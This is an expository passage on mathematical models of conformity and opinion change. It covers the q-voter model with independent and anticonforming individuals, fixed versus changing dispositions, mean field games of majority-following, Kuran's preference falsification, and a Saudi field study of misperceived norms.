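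Psychologists have argued since the late 1960s about whether behaviour depends more on personality or on the situation. According to the abstract of *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, both sides were right, because a person's behaviour varies greatly from moment to moment but her average over a long period is stable. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite measurements of how strongly people express the Big Five traits at a given moment. Only 18 to 33 per cent of the variance was between people, and the rest was within the same person over time. Conformity may differ from these traits, but a realistic population probably lies between the extremes of fixed and changing dispositions, with some people resisting the majority more often than others but few doing so always or never.

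In this section, a person's *disposition* is the probability that she resists on a given occasion. A *fixed* disposition, which physicists call "quenched", stays the same. A *changing* or "annealed" one is drawn afresh each time she reconsiders her choice. If dispositions change, nobody differs from anyone else for long, so the population behaves as if everyone had the average disposition.

### Independence and anticonformity

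The *q-voter model* makes the comparison exact. When a person reconsiders, she looks at q others chosen at random. She adopts their choice if they all agree and otherwise keeps her own. *Phase transitions in the q-voter model with two types of stochastic driving* (Nyczka, Sznajd-Weron and Cisło, 2012) adds two ways of resisting. Under *independence*, a person ignores the others and chooses A or B with equal probability. Under *anticonformity*, she chooses the opposite of what the others chose if they all agree, and otherwise keeps her own choice. A zealot ignores the others, as under independence, but never changes her choice.

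The following table shows the long-run split in a large population with fixed dispositions when q = 4 and people resist 30 per cent of the time on average. The first row also describes any population with changing dispositions and the same average.

| How often each person resists | Resistance is independence | Resistance is anticonformity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone 30% of the time | 50:50 | 68:32 |
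| Evenly spread from 0% to 60% | 70:30 | 68:32 |
| 30% of people always, the rest never | 85:15 | 68:32 |

In the last row, independent people split evenly between A and B, and nearly everyone else stays with the majority. A conformist at A leaves only if she meets four people at B, which happens about one time in 2,000 when 15 per cent of the population is at B.

If everyone is independent 30 per cent of the time, coin tosses also move people who would otherwise have stayed with the majority. Someone whom a coin toss moves from A to B can return by conforming only if she meets four people who all chose A. Near an even split, four random people agree only one time in eight, so most attempts to conform change nothing. More than three quarters of current choices therefore come from a coin toss, although people toss a coin on only 30 per cent of occasions.

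Anticonformists, by contrast, respond to the same unanimous groups as conformists. Both responses replace old choices equally often, so it doesn't matter whether the same people always resist. In *Person-Situation Debate Revisited*, Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2017) derived the same equation for anticonformity whether dispositions were fixed or changing, but different equations for independence.

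These equations also give the level of resistance above which no majority can last. Here "fixed" means that some people always resist and the others never do.

| Group size (q) | Changing independence | Fixed independence | Anticonformity, fixed or changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 27% | 75% | 38% |
| 7 | 12% | 86% | 43% |

For anticonformity the limit is (q - 1)/(2q), and for fixed independence it is twice that. For changing independence it is (q - 1)/(q - 1 + 2^(q - 1)) for q up to 5. Larger groups are less often unanimous, which weakens both conformity and anticonformity but doesn't affect independent choices, which are coin tosses.

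When q is above 5 and the people who act independently change over time, a majority can also collapse suddenly. With q = 7, the majority still includes about 82 per cent of the population just before independence reaches the limit of 12 per cent, and then disappears. Between roughly 9 and 12 per cent independence, either an even split or a majority can last, depending on where the population starts. If the same people are always independent, the majority instead shrinks gradually to an even split as independence rises.

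Fixed dispositions can also make change more gradual when people differ in how they respond to a divided group. *Nonlinear q-voter model from the quenched perspective* (Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron, 2020) considers a population in which everyone follows a unanimous group, but some people always switch when the group is divided and others never do. If everyone instead switches at random when the group is divided, then with groups of four (q = 4), both consensus and an even split can last when the probability of switching is between 21 and 25 per cent. Fixing who switches makes gradual changes more common but doesn't rule out sudden ones.

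### The balancing condition

Jędrzejewski and Mendes worked out when it matters whether dispositions are fixed or changing. Their 2025 paper, *When Does Diversity Matter?*, describes people who use one of two rules, X or Y, each time they reconsider. Their 2026 paper, *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics*, gives the derivation in more detail and applies it to further models.

Let X_BA be the probability that a person at B moves to A when she uses rule X, and X_AB the probability that a person at A moves to B. Y_BA and Y_AB are the corresponding probabilities for rule Y. All four may depend on x, the share of the population choosing A. Each person uses X with probability d, her disposition, and Y otherwise. D is the average of d over the population.

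If dispositions are fixed, take all the people with the same d and let x_d be the share of them choosing A. This share changes at the rate

(1 - x_d)[dX_BA + (1 - d)Y_BA] - x_d[dX_AB + (1 - d)Y_AB].

The first term counts people moving to A, and the second counts people moving to B. Averaging over everyone gives the rate at which x changes:

DX_BA + (1 - D)Y_BA - (Y_AB + Y_BA)x - [(X_AB + X_BA) - (Y_AB + Y_BA)]M,

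where M is the average of d × x_d. M depends on how dispositions are distributed and on which people currently choose A. If dispositions change, nobody's current choice is related to her next disposition, so M is simply D × x. The two cases therefore differ only in M, and M drops out if

X_AB + X_BA = Y_AB + Y_BA

for every value of x. This is the *balancing condition*. When it holds, x changes at the same rate whether dispositions are fixed or changing, and only their average matters.

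The rate of change then depends only on x, so x cannot rise through 60 per cent at one time and fall through it at another. It can only move in one direction, towards a resting point, which makes lasting cycles impossible. With fixed dispositions and no balance, the same overall share can come from different divisions within the population, and how the share changes next depends on the division.

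The sum X_AB + X_BA can be read as how often rule X replaces a person's current choice with a new one, which may be the same as the old one. In the q-voter model, the sum is x^q + (1 - x)^q for both conformity and anticonformity. For independence it is 1, because a coin toss replaces the old choice every time.

Sznajd-Weron and colleagues also let independent people change their choice with a probability f other than one half, so their probabilities of switching in each direction add up to 2f. If the same people are always independent, f does not affect the long-run split, because these people end up evenly divided whatever its value. If dispositions change and q = 4, lowering f from 50 to 10 per cent raises the highest level of independence at which a majority can persist from 27 to 65 per cent. At f = 1/16, independence and conformity replace choices equally often near an even split, and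 this limit is 75 per cent whether dispositions are fixed or changing.

The balancing condition always holds if people choose without regard to their current choice. If someone using rule Y picks A with probability F whatever her current choice, then Y_BA = F and Y_AB = 1 - F, which add up to 1. People choose this way in the equation for the average choice from earlier sections, so its equilibria are the same whether half the population always leans towards A and half towards B, or everyone draws one of these leanings at random each time.

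Jędrzejewski and Hernández found a special case of the condition in *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies* (2023). In their model, people either judge the options for themselves or copy others. Let S(x) be the probability that a copier switches to the other option when a share x of people hold it. If S(x) + S(1 - x) = 1, only the average tendency to copy matters. The conformist curves in an earlier section have this property, but the q-voter's curve, x^q, does not when q is above 1.

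### When fixed dispositions produce cycles

Anticonformity satisfies the balancing condition in the q-voter model because anticonformists and conformists respond to groups of the same size. Jędrzejewski and Mendes let the sizes differ. An anticonformist at B moves to A with probability (1 - x)^k, and a conformist at B moves to A with probability x^n. The probabilities of moving from A to B are x^k and (1 - x)^n. The condition becomes

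x^k + (1 - x)^k = x^n + (1 - x)^n,

which holds for every x if k = n.

Jędrzejewski and Mendes compared four distributions of dispositions, each with an average of 50 per cent anticonformity. With k = n = 6, all four populations follow the same path to an even split, whether dispositions are fixed or changing. With k = 6 and n = 2, all four reach the same majority of about 70 per cent when dispositions change, but fixed dispositions lead to different results.

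| Fixed dispositions (share of the time spent anticonforming) | Long-run outcome with k = 6 and n = 2 |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone close to 50% | majority of about 70% |
| Spread from 0% to 100%, with most people near the middle | majority of about 65% |
| Evenly spread from 0% to 100% | majority keeps swinging between A and B |
| Nearly everyone close to 0% or 100% | swings that die out at an even split |

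The swings occur because conformity acts faster than anticonformity. Near an even split, conformity changes a person's choice half the time, but anticonformity does so only one time in 32. Suppose A gains a small lead. People who mostly conform soon join it, while those who mostly anticonform slowly leave for B. Once enough of them have moved, B takes the lead, the conformists follow, and the process repeats in the other direction. This cycle depends on a lasting group of slow anticonformists, which doesn't exist if dispositions change.

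Even equal exponents do not guarantee balance. If conformists reconsider twice as often as anticonformists, the condition fails, and the distribution of fixed dispositions matters again. Jędrzejewski and Mendes warn that the insensitivity found in the q-voter model comes from a particular formula, not from anticonformity in general. A verbal theory that some people like to oppose the majority isn't precise enough to predict whether lasting differences between people will affect the outcome.

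The result also assumes a large population in which anyone can meet anyone else. On networks, fixed and changing dispositions can lead to different outcomes even when the condition holds, especially if people have few neighbours. The derivation assumes that people reconsider one at a time. It allows only two rules, so it doesn't cover a population that combines conformity, independence and anticonformity.

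With three or more options, fixing dispositions can have the opposite effect to the one it has in the two-option model with independence. *When heterogeneity drives hysteresis* (2025) reports that, in a well-mixed population with three or more options, changing anticonformity produces only gradual transitions, whereas fixed anticonformity can produce sudden ones, after which the outcome depends on the population's history. The rule from the physics of disordered materials that fixed differences make change more gradual therefore cannot be relied on for elections with several candidates.

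### Evidence that could separate the two

If 30 per cent of people resist the majority on one occasion, that observation alone cannot show whether dispositions are fixed or changing. Observing the same people twice is more informative. If 30 per cent always resist and the rest never do, 30 per cent resist both times and nobody resists exactly once. If everyone has a 30 per cent chance of resisting each time, 9 per cent resist twice and 42 per cent once. Intermediate cases are harder to detect. If each person has a fixed chance of resisting, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 60 per cent, 12 per cent resist twice and 36 per cent once. In a sample of 100, chance could easily hide the difference between 9 and 12 per cent, so researchers need many people or many observations of each person.

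In Asch's experiment, each of the 123 students chose 12 times whether to follow the majority. If every student had had the same 36.8 per cent chance of following it on each trial, there would have been only about a 40 per cent chance that even one student never did. In fact, 29 never did. The students clearly differed during the session, though some may have kept giving the same kind of answer to remain consistent. Only a later session could show whether the differences lasted. Personality questionnaires are a poor substitute, since they explained little of the conformity in the Bern replication.

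*Playing nice*, a study of conformity in memory, found a correlation of 0.37 between 94 people's conformity scores in two parts of an experiment. People who conformed more in one part tended to conform more in the other, but not reliably. A low correlation can mean that dispositions change or that the scores are noisy. If each score had a test-retest correlation of only 0.5, the underlying tendencies would correlate at about 0.74. Noise is a serious possibility, because *Are we capturing individual differences?* found that some social-cognition tasks with robust average effects are poorly suited to measuring differences between people.

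The time between tests matters too. A disposition counts as fixed if it lasts much longer than the population takes to settle. A mood that lasts all afternoon counts as fixed in a one-hour meeting, but as changing in the case of a social norm that develops over ten years.

Researchers also need to vary whether the majority is right. A student who contradicts a wrong majority may be independent or anticonformist. When the majority is right about an easy question, an independent student will agree with it, while an anticonformist will give the wrong answer.

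Sznajd-Weron and colleagues give a different argument for treating dispositions as changing. When they simulated fixed dispositions, neither f nor the density of the network affected the outcome, which they consider unrealistic. This is weak evidence about people, because another rule for conforming could make those factors matter even if dispositions were fixed.

An experiment could avoid having to measure natural dispositions by controlling who sees others' choices. In some groups, the same 30 per cent of participants would never see those choices, while in other groups each participant would not see them in a random 30 per cent of rounds. Jędrzejewski and Hernández suggest that such comparisons could help determine the shape of the conformity function. If participants respond only to what they currently see, and the two sets of groups settle at different majorities, the function cannot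 be symmetric.

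## A game between the majority's pull and one's own type

In most of the models so far, people respond to choices others have already made, but sometimes they need to anticipate what others will have chosen by a later date. Suppose the staff of a large firm use two incompatible programs, A and B, and nobody can change after the end of the year. From then on, each person benefits from using the same program as most colleagues, but she also has a lasting preference for A or B. Changing programs takes effort, and how much is worthwhile depends on which program she expects most colleagues to be using at the end of the year. That in turn depends on how much effort they make.

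A *mean field game* describes a very large population whose members plan ahead in this way. Two groups developed the theory independently in the mid-2000s: Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. As in Brock and Durlauf's model, each person takes the average choice as given. The method is to assume a forecast of that average, work out everyone's best plan, and calculate the average that those plans produce. If the result equals the forecast, the plans form an equilibrium. In Brock and Durlauf's model, however, people choose only once, and changing sides carries no penalty.

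### The rules

In *Polarization and Coherence in Mean Field Games*, Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti (2023) study a game of this kind in which each person has a lasting preference but also wants to be with the majority. Each person has a current choice x, coded +1 or -1 as before, and a type y, which is +ε for the half who prefer A and -ε for the half who prefer B. Types are unrelated to starting choices. The game runs from time 0, when the average choice is m₀, to time T.

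At every moment each person sets a rate u at which she is likely to switch. In a short time dt she switches with probability u dt, and trying at rate u costs her u²/2 per unit of time. Doubling the rate quadruples the cost, so it is cheaper to spread effort out than to leave it all to the last minute. At time T she receives

x(m + y),

where m is the final average choice. If m = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, someone who prefers B receives 0.3 if she ends at A and -0.3 if she ends at B.

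The strength of conformity, J, is 1 in this game. Doubling the time horizon, T, is equivalent to keeping the original length and doubling the final reward. T therefore plays much the same role as β, the sensitivity of choice to payoff, in the equation for the average choice.

### How hard to try

For a given forecast m, a person wants to end at A if m + y is positive and at B if it is negative. If g is the absolute value of m + y, ending on the side she wants is worth 2g more to her than ending on the other.

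Let G(t) be the advantage, at time t, of already being on that side. Someone on the other side who tries to switch at rate u gains uG per unit of time on average and pays u²/2. Her best rate is u = G, which leaves a net gain of G²/2. The advantage of already being on the right side is smaller when more time remains, because people on the wrong side can still switch. It satisfies

dG/dt = G²/2, with G(T) = 2g,

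and the solution is

G(t) = 2g / [1 + g(T - t)].

People on the side they want make no effort, and the others try harder as the deadline approaches. If g = 1 and T = 1, the switching rate rises from 1 at the start to 2 at the end. Adding up the rate over the whole period gives the probability that someone who starts on the wrong side is still there at the deadline:

1 / (1 + gT)².

This is one in four when g = 1 and T = 1, and one in sixteen when T = 3.

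Among people who want to end at A, the final average choice is therefore

1 - (1 - m₀)/(1 + gT)²,

and among people who want to end at B it is

-1 + (1 + m₀)/(1 + gT)².

The last step is to apply the appropriate formula to each type and average the two results. The forecast is an equilibrium if this average equals m.

### Two worked cases

Suppose m₀ = 0.25, so that 62.5 per cent of people start at A, and T = 1. The equation has one solution when ε = 0.1 and one when ε = 0.8.

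| | Weak types (ε = 0.1) | Strong types (ε = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Final average choice, m | 0.754 | 0.120 |
| m + y for people who prefer A | 0.854 | 0.920 |
| m + y for people who prefer B | 0.654 | -0.680 |
| Final average among people who prefer A | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Final average among people who prefer B | 0.73 | -0.56 |
| Share of everyone at A | 88% | 56% |

With weak types, m + y is positive for everyone, so even people who prefer B try to reach A. Of those who prefer B and start there, about 37 per cent fail to switch in time. The others join the majority, which grows from 62.5 to 88 per cent.

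With strong types, the sign of m + y differs between the two groups, and each group moves towards the option it prefers. People who prefer A behave almost as before. Among people who prefer B, the share at A falls from 62.5 to 22 per cent. A keeps a small lead only because more people started there and some who wanted to leave didn't manage to.

### What "polarised" means here

Dai Pra and colleagues classify equilibria by two properties. An equilibrium is *polarised* if the majority is large enough to outweigh every type, so that everyone wants to be on the same side. It is *coherent* if the final majority is on the same side as the initial one. If A has the initial majority, there are four classes.

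| Final average | Class | Where people try to go |
|---|---|---|
| Above ε | Polarised, coherent | Everyone to A |
| Between 0 and ε | Unpolarised, coherent | Each to the preferred option, with A ahead |
| Between -ε and 0 | Unpolarised, incoherent | Each to the preferred option, with B ahead |
| Below -ε | Polarised, incoherent | Everyone to B |

This is nearly the reverse of ordinary usage, in which a polarised population has split into two opposed camps. Here, that is the *unpolarised* case. The polarised case is usually close to consensus, but it may not be if people have little time to move. With ε = 0.1 and a horizon close to zero, the population stays at m = 0.25. That counts as polarised because 0.25 is more than 0.1, although more than a third of people are still at B.

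### When the forecast decides the outcome

If T is small, there is only one equilibrium, and it is coherent. People can't move far before the deadline, so no forecast can change the outcome much. With more time, a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Suppose again that m₀ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, but T = 3. If people expect nearly everyone to end at A, 97 per cent do, but if they expect nearly everyone to end at B, 95 per cent end there, even though most of them started at A. In a third equilibrium, each type moves to its own option and B finishes slightly ahead.

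For m₀ = 0.25, Dai Pra and colleagues map every combination of ε and T and find nine regions, two with one equilibrium, four with three equilibria and three with five. Some classes of equilibrium appear only for certain values of ε, the strength of type. If ε is at most m₀, the initial majority outweighs every type, and a polarised coherent equilibrium exists for every T. If ε is at least (1 + m₀)/2, here 0.625, there is always an unpolarised coherent equilibrium. An unpolarised incoherent equilibrium requires ε to be below (1 - m₀)/2, here 0.375.

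The number of equilibria doesn't rise or fall steadily with either quantity. The following solutions are for m₀ = 0.25 and ε = 0.51.

| Time horizon (T) | Equilibrium values of m |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.43, 0.49, 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.3 | 0.27, 0.40, 0.70 |
| 3 | -0.79, -0.63, 0.06, 0.47, 0.91 |

If T is held at 3 and ε varies instead, the game has three equilibria at ε = 0.1, five at 0.51, three at 0.6 and one at 0.8.

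A very long horizon helps explain the five equilibria at T = 3, because everyone then has time to reach the side she wants with little effort. If ε is below 1, everybody can end at A (m close to 1), everybody can end at B (m close to -1), or each type can end at its own option (m close to 0). The other two equilibria have m near ε and -ε. In these, one type is almost indifferent and makes so little effort that many of its members stay where they are.

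The effect of T on a population that starts evenly split shows why there is no steady trend. With m₀ = 0, an even split is always an equilibrium. If people instead expect a very small majority m, their responses produce an average of about

2Tm / (1 + εT)³.

A forecast error grows if the factor multiplying m is above 1, as in the equation for the average choice. Without types, the factor is 2T, so the critical horizon is T = 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the factor is 0.75 at T = 0.5, 1.48 at T = 2.5 and 0.74 at T = 10. Lengthening a short horizon raises the factor because it gives people more time to act on a small expected majority. Lengthening it further eventually lowers the factor, because almost everyone can reach the option she prefers and a slight change in the forecast alters few final choices. If ε is above about 0.30, the factor stays below 1 for every T.

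### What a finite group does

A real group has a finite number of members, who can respond to each other's switches as they happen. Dai Pra and colleagues assume everyone always knows how many people of each type are at A. One can then work backwards from the deadline, T. The final rewards determine how much effort is worthwhile just before T, which determines how much is worthwhile a moment earlier, and so on back to the start. This gives exactly one equilibrium for any finite number of players, even when the mean field game has five.

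Dai Pra and colleagues could not prove which of the five the finite game approaches as the group grows, so they solved the game numerically for 30 and 60 people and simulated each case 100 times. Larger groups quickly become impractical because the game requires 1,024 linked equations for 30 people and 3,844 for 60.

On average, the simulated groups always ended with the majority on the side where it started. Whether that majority outweighed everyone's type depended on ε and T. The following cases have 60 people, m₀ = 0.1 and T = 2. The published table gives T = 1 for these runs, but the equilibria it lists solve the equation only with T = 2. Payoffs are the expected final reward minus the cost of effort.

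| Strength of types (ε) | Coherent equilibrium (m) | Payoff of people who prefer A | Payoff of people who prefer B | Average in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.14 | not reached |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.12 | not reached |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

A slight increase in stubbornness, from 0.45 to 0.5, reduces the share at A from 90 to 52 per cent. In both cases the group settles on whichever of the two equilibria shown is better for people who prefer B, the option that starts in the minority. This isn't always the best outcome overall, since at ε = 0.5 the larger majority would still have given people a much higher average payoff. Each case also has a third coherent equilibrium between the two shown, in which people who prefer B do worse than in either.

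Dai Pra and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a large finite group approaches the coherent equilibrium with the lowest cost for people whose preferred option starts in the minority. In 12 cases with 60 people, the simulated average was always within 0.04 of the value this rule predicts. Some of those cases have only one equilibrium, so they can't test the rule. The others support it, because the competing equilibria are usually much further apart than 0.04, but they cover only a few combinations of m₀, ε and T.

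The rule also predicts reversals as the horizon T grows. With m₀ = 0.25 and ε = 0.52, the only equilibrium at short horizons is unpolarised. A polarised equilibrium appears at about T = 0.86, and the simulated groups of 30 move to it. Near T = 8.9 they move back to the unpolarised one. These changes are gradual in the simulations, perhaps because the groups are small.

The payoffs of people who prefer B explain the second change. With a very long horizon, effort hardly matters. They then receive 1 - ε if everyone is at A and ε if each type is at its own option, so they do better with two camps whenever ε is above one half. With a shorter horizon, effort matters more, and fewer of them have to switch if everyone heads for A: the 37.5 per cent who start at B, rather than the 62.5 per cent who start at A. At ε = 0.52, the lower effort outweighs the small advantage of two camps until T reaches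 about 8.9.

The overall loss from this can be large. At T = 12, the outcome selected by the rule gives people who prefer B a payoff of 0.43 instead of 0.42, and people who prefer A a payoff of 0.47 instead of 1.45.

Dai Pra and colleagues suggest that people who prefer A impose a coherent outcome, and people who prefer B then decide whether it is polarised. This explanation is incomplete because neither group decides anything together. Each person chooses only her own effort, and nobody has shown why these separate choices should produce the outcome that is best for one type.

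The remaining equilibria are still meaningful, because if everyone in a large finite group follows the plan from any equilibrium of the mean field game, nobody can gain much by being the only one to depart from it. The majority can therefore even reverse if people act on a shared forecast and don't adjust their plans to the current count.

### What is proved without types

Much more is known about the same game when nobody has a preference between A and B. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, show that it has one equilibrium for a short horizon and three for a long one. The horizon at which this changes is the solution of

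|m₀| = (2T - 1)²(T + 4) / (27T).

It rises from 0.5 for an evenly split start to 2 for a unanimous one, and is about 1.1 when m₀ = 0.25. One of the three equilibria keeps the initial majority, and the other two reverse it.

Cecchin and colleagues prove that, from any start other than an even split, the finite game approaches the equilibrium that keeps the initial majority as the number of players grows. They do this mainly by showing that people already in the majority never try to leave it, so the majority can only grow and the population never crosses an even split. The average gap between a person's path in the finite game and in the mean field game is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of players. This constant becomes very large for starts close to an even split, so when the initial majority is narrow, the bound may be informative only if the group is very large.

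This argument fails once people have types, because someone who prefers B may leave A even when the majority is there. In the worked example with ε = 0.8, most people who start at A but prefer B leave.

Without types, the selected equilibrium also minimizes total effort per person minus m²/2. The average final reward from agreement is m², so this quantity includes only half of that reward. The selected equilibrium still gives the average person the highest payoff of the three, because it has the largest final majority and the fewest people who need to switch. In this game, what the group does therefore conflicts with what would be best for it on average only when types are added.

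In simulations, a group that starts evenly split ends with a majority for A half the time and a majority for B the other half, but Cecchin and colleagues leave this unproved. Results for related games are similar. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) gives an example in which people choose positions on a continuous scale. The game has two equilibria on opposite sides and one in the middle, and the finite games do not approach the middle one.

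*Symmetry-breaking in a discrete-choice LQG mean-field game* (Rezaei Lori and Grover, 2026) proves that an even split can become unstable in another game without types. People steer along a line towards one of two equally good destinations, and the game penalizes effort and distance from the average position along the way. When the penalty for distance is large enough, a small error in the forecast grows as people respond to it, and two equilibria with opposite majorities exist.

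In their numerical example, the even split becomes unstable when the penalty reaches 13.78. At a penalty of 15, the larger group contains 76 per cent of the population, so what they call consensus can leave a sizeable minority. They stress that they are describing how forecasts change when people revise them, not how a population moves over time.

### Majorities that rise and fall

A deadline limits how often a majority can change hands. Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti (2018), in *Climb on the Bandwagon*, consider a game without types or a deadline. People receive Jxm continuously, pay for effort as before, and discount future payoffs at a rate λ, which is small if they are patient. (The paper varies the cost of effort and keeps J at 1, but this is equivalent.)

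If J is at most λ²/8, there is one equilibrium from any uneven start, and the population moves steadily towards unanimity on the side that started ahead. If J is larger, a population that starts close to an even split has several equilibria. In some of them, the lead passes back and forth before everyone ends on one side. People who care enough about the future may leave a narrow majority because they expect it to lose its lead, and by leaving they help make that happen.

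The swings can go on forever if joining a majority is harder than leaving it. In one example, as the population approaches unanimity, trying to join the majority takes up to three times as much effort as trying to leave it at the same rate. With λ = 0.5, permanent cycles then exist when J is above about 4.56. As a majority grows, fewer people find it worth joining. Its members also expect it to collapse eventually, and leaving is easier while it is still large, so some leave early. Others follow, and the same thing later happens on the other side. Two equilibria that lead to unanimity also exist under these conditions, so the model allows cycles but doesn't imply they will occur.

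Höfer and Soner (2024), in *Synchronization Games*, add random switching. Besides any switches they try to make, people change sides by accident at a rate r. As with independence in the previous section, this keeps returning people to the minority, so unanimity is impossible. If people start evenly divided, they can stay that way for any J, but lasting majorities exist only if J is above

r(λ + 2r).

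With r = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the critical value of J is 0.6. Below it, every population returns to an even split. The larger side contains about 65 per cent of the population when J = 1 and 77 per cent when J = 2.

If J exceeds the critical value by more than λ²/8, populations that start near an even split again have equilibria in which the lead switches from one choice to the other before a majority settles. Soner (2024), in slides also titled *Synchronization Games*, points out that the game without random switching is the one in *Climb on the Bandwagon*. Setting r to 0 gives the same condition for temporary swings as in that paper, J above λ²/8.

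Permanent cycles can occur in this game even if joining a majority is no harder than leaving it. If people care only about their long-run average payoff, with no discounting, and J is above 2r², there are infinitely many equilibria in which the majority keeps switching sides, as well as the even split and the two lasting majorities. These cycles depend on foresight. Everyone wants to agree with the majority, so people who looked only at the current average would have no reason to leave the side that was ahead.

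## When people say one thing and think another

Some students in Asch's experiment came to believe the majority's wrong answer, which psychologists call *conversion*. Others repeated it without believing it, which they call *compliance*. A student who had only complied would go back to choosing the correct line if the majority left the room.

People can also do the opposite and start showing what they really think. *Think then act or act then think?* (Jędrzejewski, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2018) describes a couple at a dance who want to dance but don't want to be alone on the floor. When another couple starts, they join in. Their wishes have not changed, but their behaviour now matches them. Psychologists call this *disinhibitory contagion*, and a single example can be enough to cause it.

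### Hidden opposition

*Preference falsification* means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. Kuran (1989) uses it in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In his model, people publicly support either the government or the opposition. They gain reputation by supporting a side that has many public supporters, and lose integrity by misrepresenting what they think. One person's support hardly affects who governs, so people ignore that effect when they choose.

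In a simple version, v is a person's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and S is the share of people she expects to support the opposition publicly. Supporting the opposition is worth S + v to her, and supporting the government is worth (1 - S) + (1 - v). She therefore joins the opposition once S reaches 1 - v, which is her threshold in Granovetter's sense. As an example, suppose a hundred people have the following preferences.

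| Number of people | Private preference (v) | Public opposition needed before they join |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 40 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 75% |

Suppose 80 out of 100 people privately prefer the opposition. If everyone expects five opponents, only five speak out, and the other 95 publicly support the government. Now suppose a false rumour convinces people that there are eight opponents. Fifteen more people join, and the number of opponents rises to 20, then 40, 80 and finally 100, which brings down the government.

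The last twenty people to join still prefer the old government, so the new consensus also exaggerates agreement. But it is much more stable than the old one. Three extra opponents could overturn the government's 95 per cent support, while the opposition keeps its majority unless people come to expect that fewer than 8 per cent support it.

Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the shift that a revolution would produce minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. Here the potential is 0.95 - 0.03, or 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the society looks calm. Discontent can also grow without visible signs. If the forty people at 0.65 moved to 0.9, there would still be only five public opponents. In one of Kuran's own cases, a fifth of the population privately favours the opposition as strongly as possible, but nobody supports it publicly.

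Kuran's main historical example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure, and in the spring of 1978 even Khomeini privately expected him to survive. *Now out of Never* (1991) explains the surprise of the East European revolutions of 1989 in the same way. The theory fits these events, but nobody was measuring private opinion reliably at the time, so some of the sudden change may have come from people really changing their minds. *When do institutions suddenly collapse?* fills in parts of the model that Kuran left unspecified and simulates what makes such cascades more or less likely.

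### Being wrong about what others think

Under Kuran's account, everyone in the example could know that eighty people privately prefer the opposition and still keep quiet, because reputation depends on what people say in public. In *pluralistic ignorance*, by contrast, most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly think that most others hold the opposite one. People who keep quiet for fear of disapproval can sustain this mistake.

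*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) measured private and perceived opinion in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about thirty from the same area. On average, the men knew half of their group. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their group would agree, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

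The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. They contacted the men again three to five months later.

| Outcome | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
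| Wife had interviewed for such a job | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment is small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences are not. The husbands reported the later outcomes, and about a quarter of the original men are missing from that data. Among men who had not overestimated support, learning the true figure raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent. It had no clear effect on the other men, although the study was too small to establish that the two groups responded differently.

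The first result shows that men underestimated the size of a majority. Only the later guess of 44 per cent strictly meets the definition of pluralistic ignorance, because a man who guesses 63 per cent does not think that most others disagree with him. Two thirds of the men who learned the true figure still preferred the gift card, so misperception was not the only obstacle.

Men might have claimed to support women's work because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues used a *list experiment* in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Each man said only how many statements on a list he agreed with, and only some of the lists included the statement about women's work. The difference between the average counts for the two kinds of list gives the share of men who agreed with that statement, without revealing any one man's answer. The list experiment put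 support at 80 per cent, and direct questioning put it at 82 per cent.

A recruitment experiment tested whether correcting women's beliefs about men's views would change the women's own job choices. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in malls for 20 per cent more pay. Telling the women that 82 per cent of young married men supported women's work raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 per cent.

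The correction is unlikely to have worked mainly by changing men's own opinions rather than their fear of disapproval, because its effect on sign-ups was just as large among men who already supported women's work. But agreeing that women should be *allowed* to work is a limited kind of support. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicates the underestimation but finds markedly different patterns when the questions concern effects on the family.

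### Copying what others show

*Consensus time in a voter model with concealed and publicly expressed opinions* (Gastner, Oborny and Gulyás, 2018) models how private and public opinions change together, using three kinds of event. At rate c, a person copies the public opinion of someone chosen at random. At rate e, she *externalizes*, meaning she starts saying what she thinks. At rate i, she *internalizes*, meaning she comes to believe what she has been saying.

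Let E be the share of people who express A and V the share who privately favour it. A finite population always reaches consensus in this *concealed voter model*, and the probability that everyone ends at A is

(iE + eV) / (e + i).

In Kuran's example, 95 of a hundred people publicly supported the government and 20 privately preferred it. If they followed these rules and externalized as often as they internalized, the government would win with probability 0.575. If they externalized four times as often as they internalized, the probability would be 0.35.

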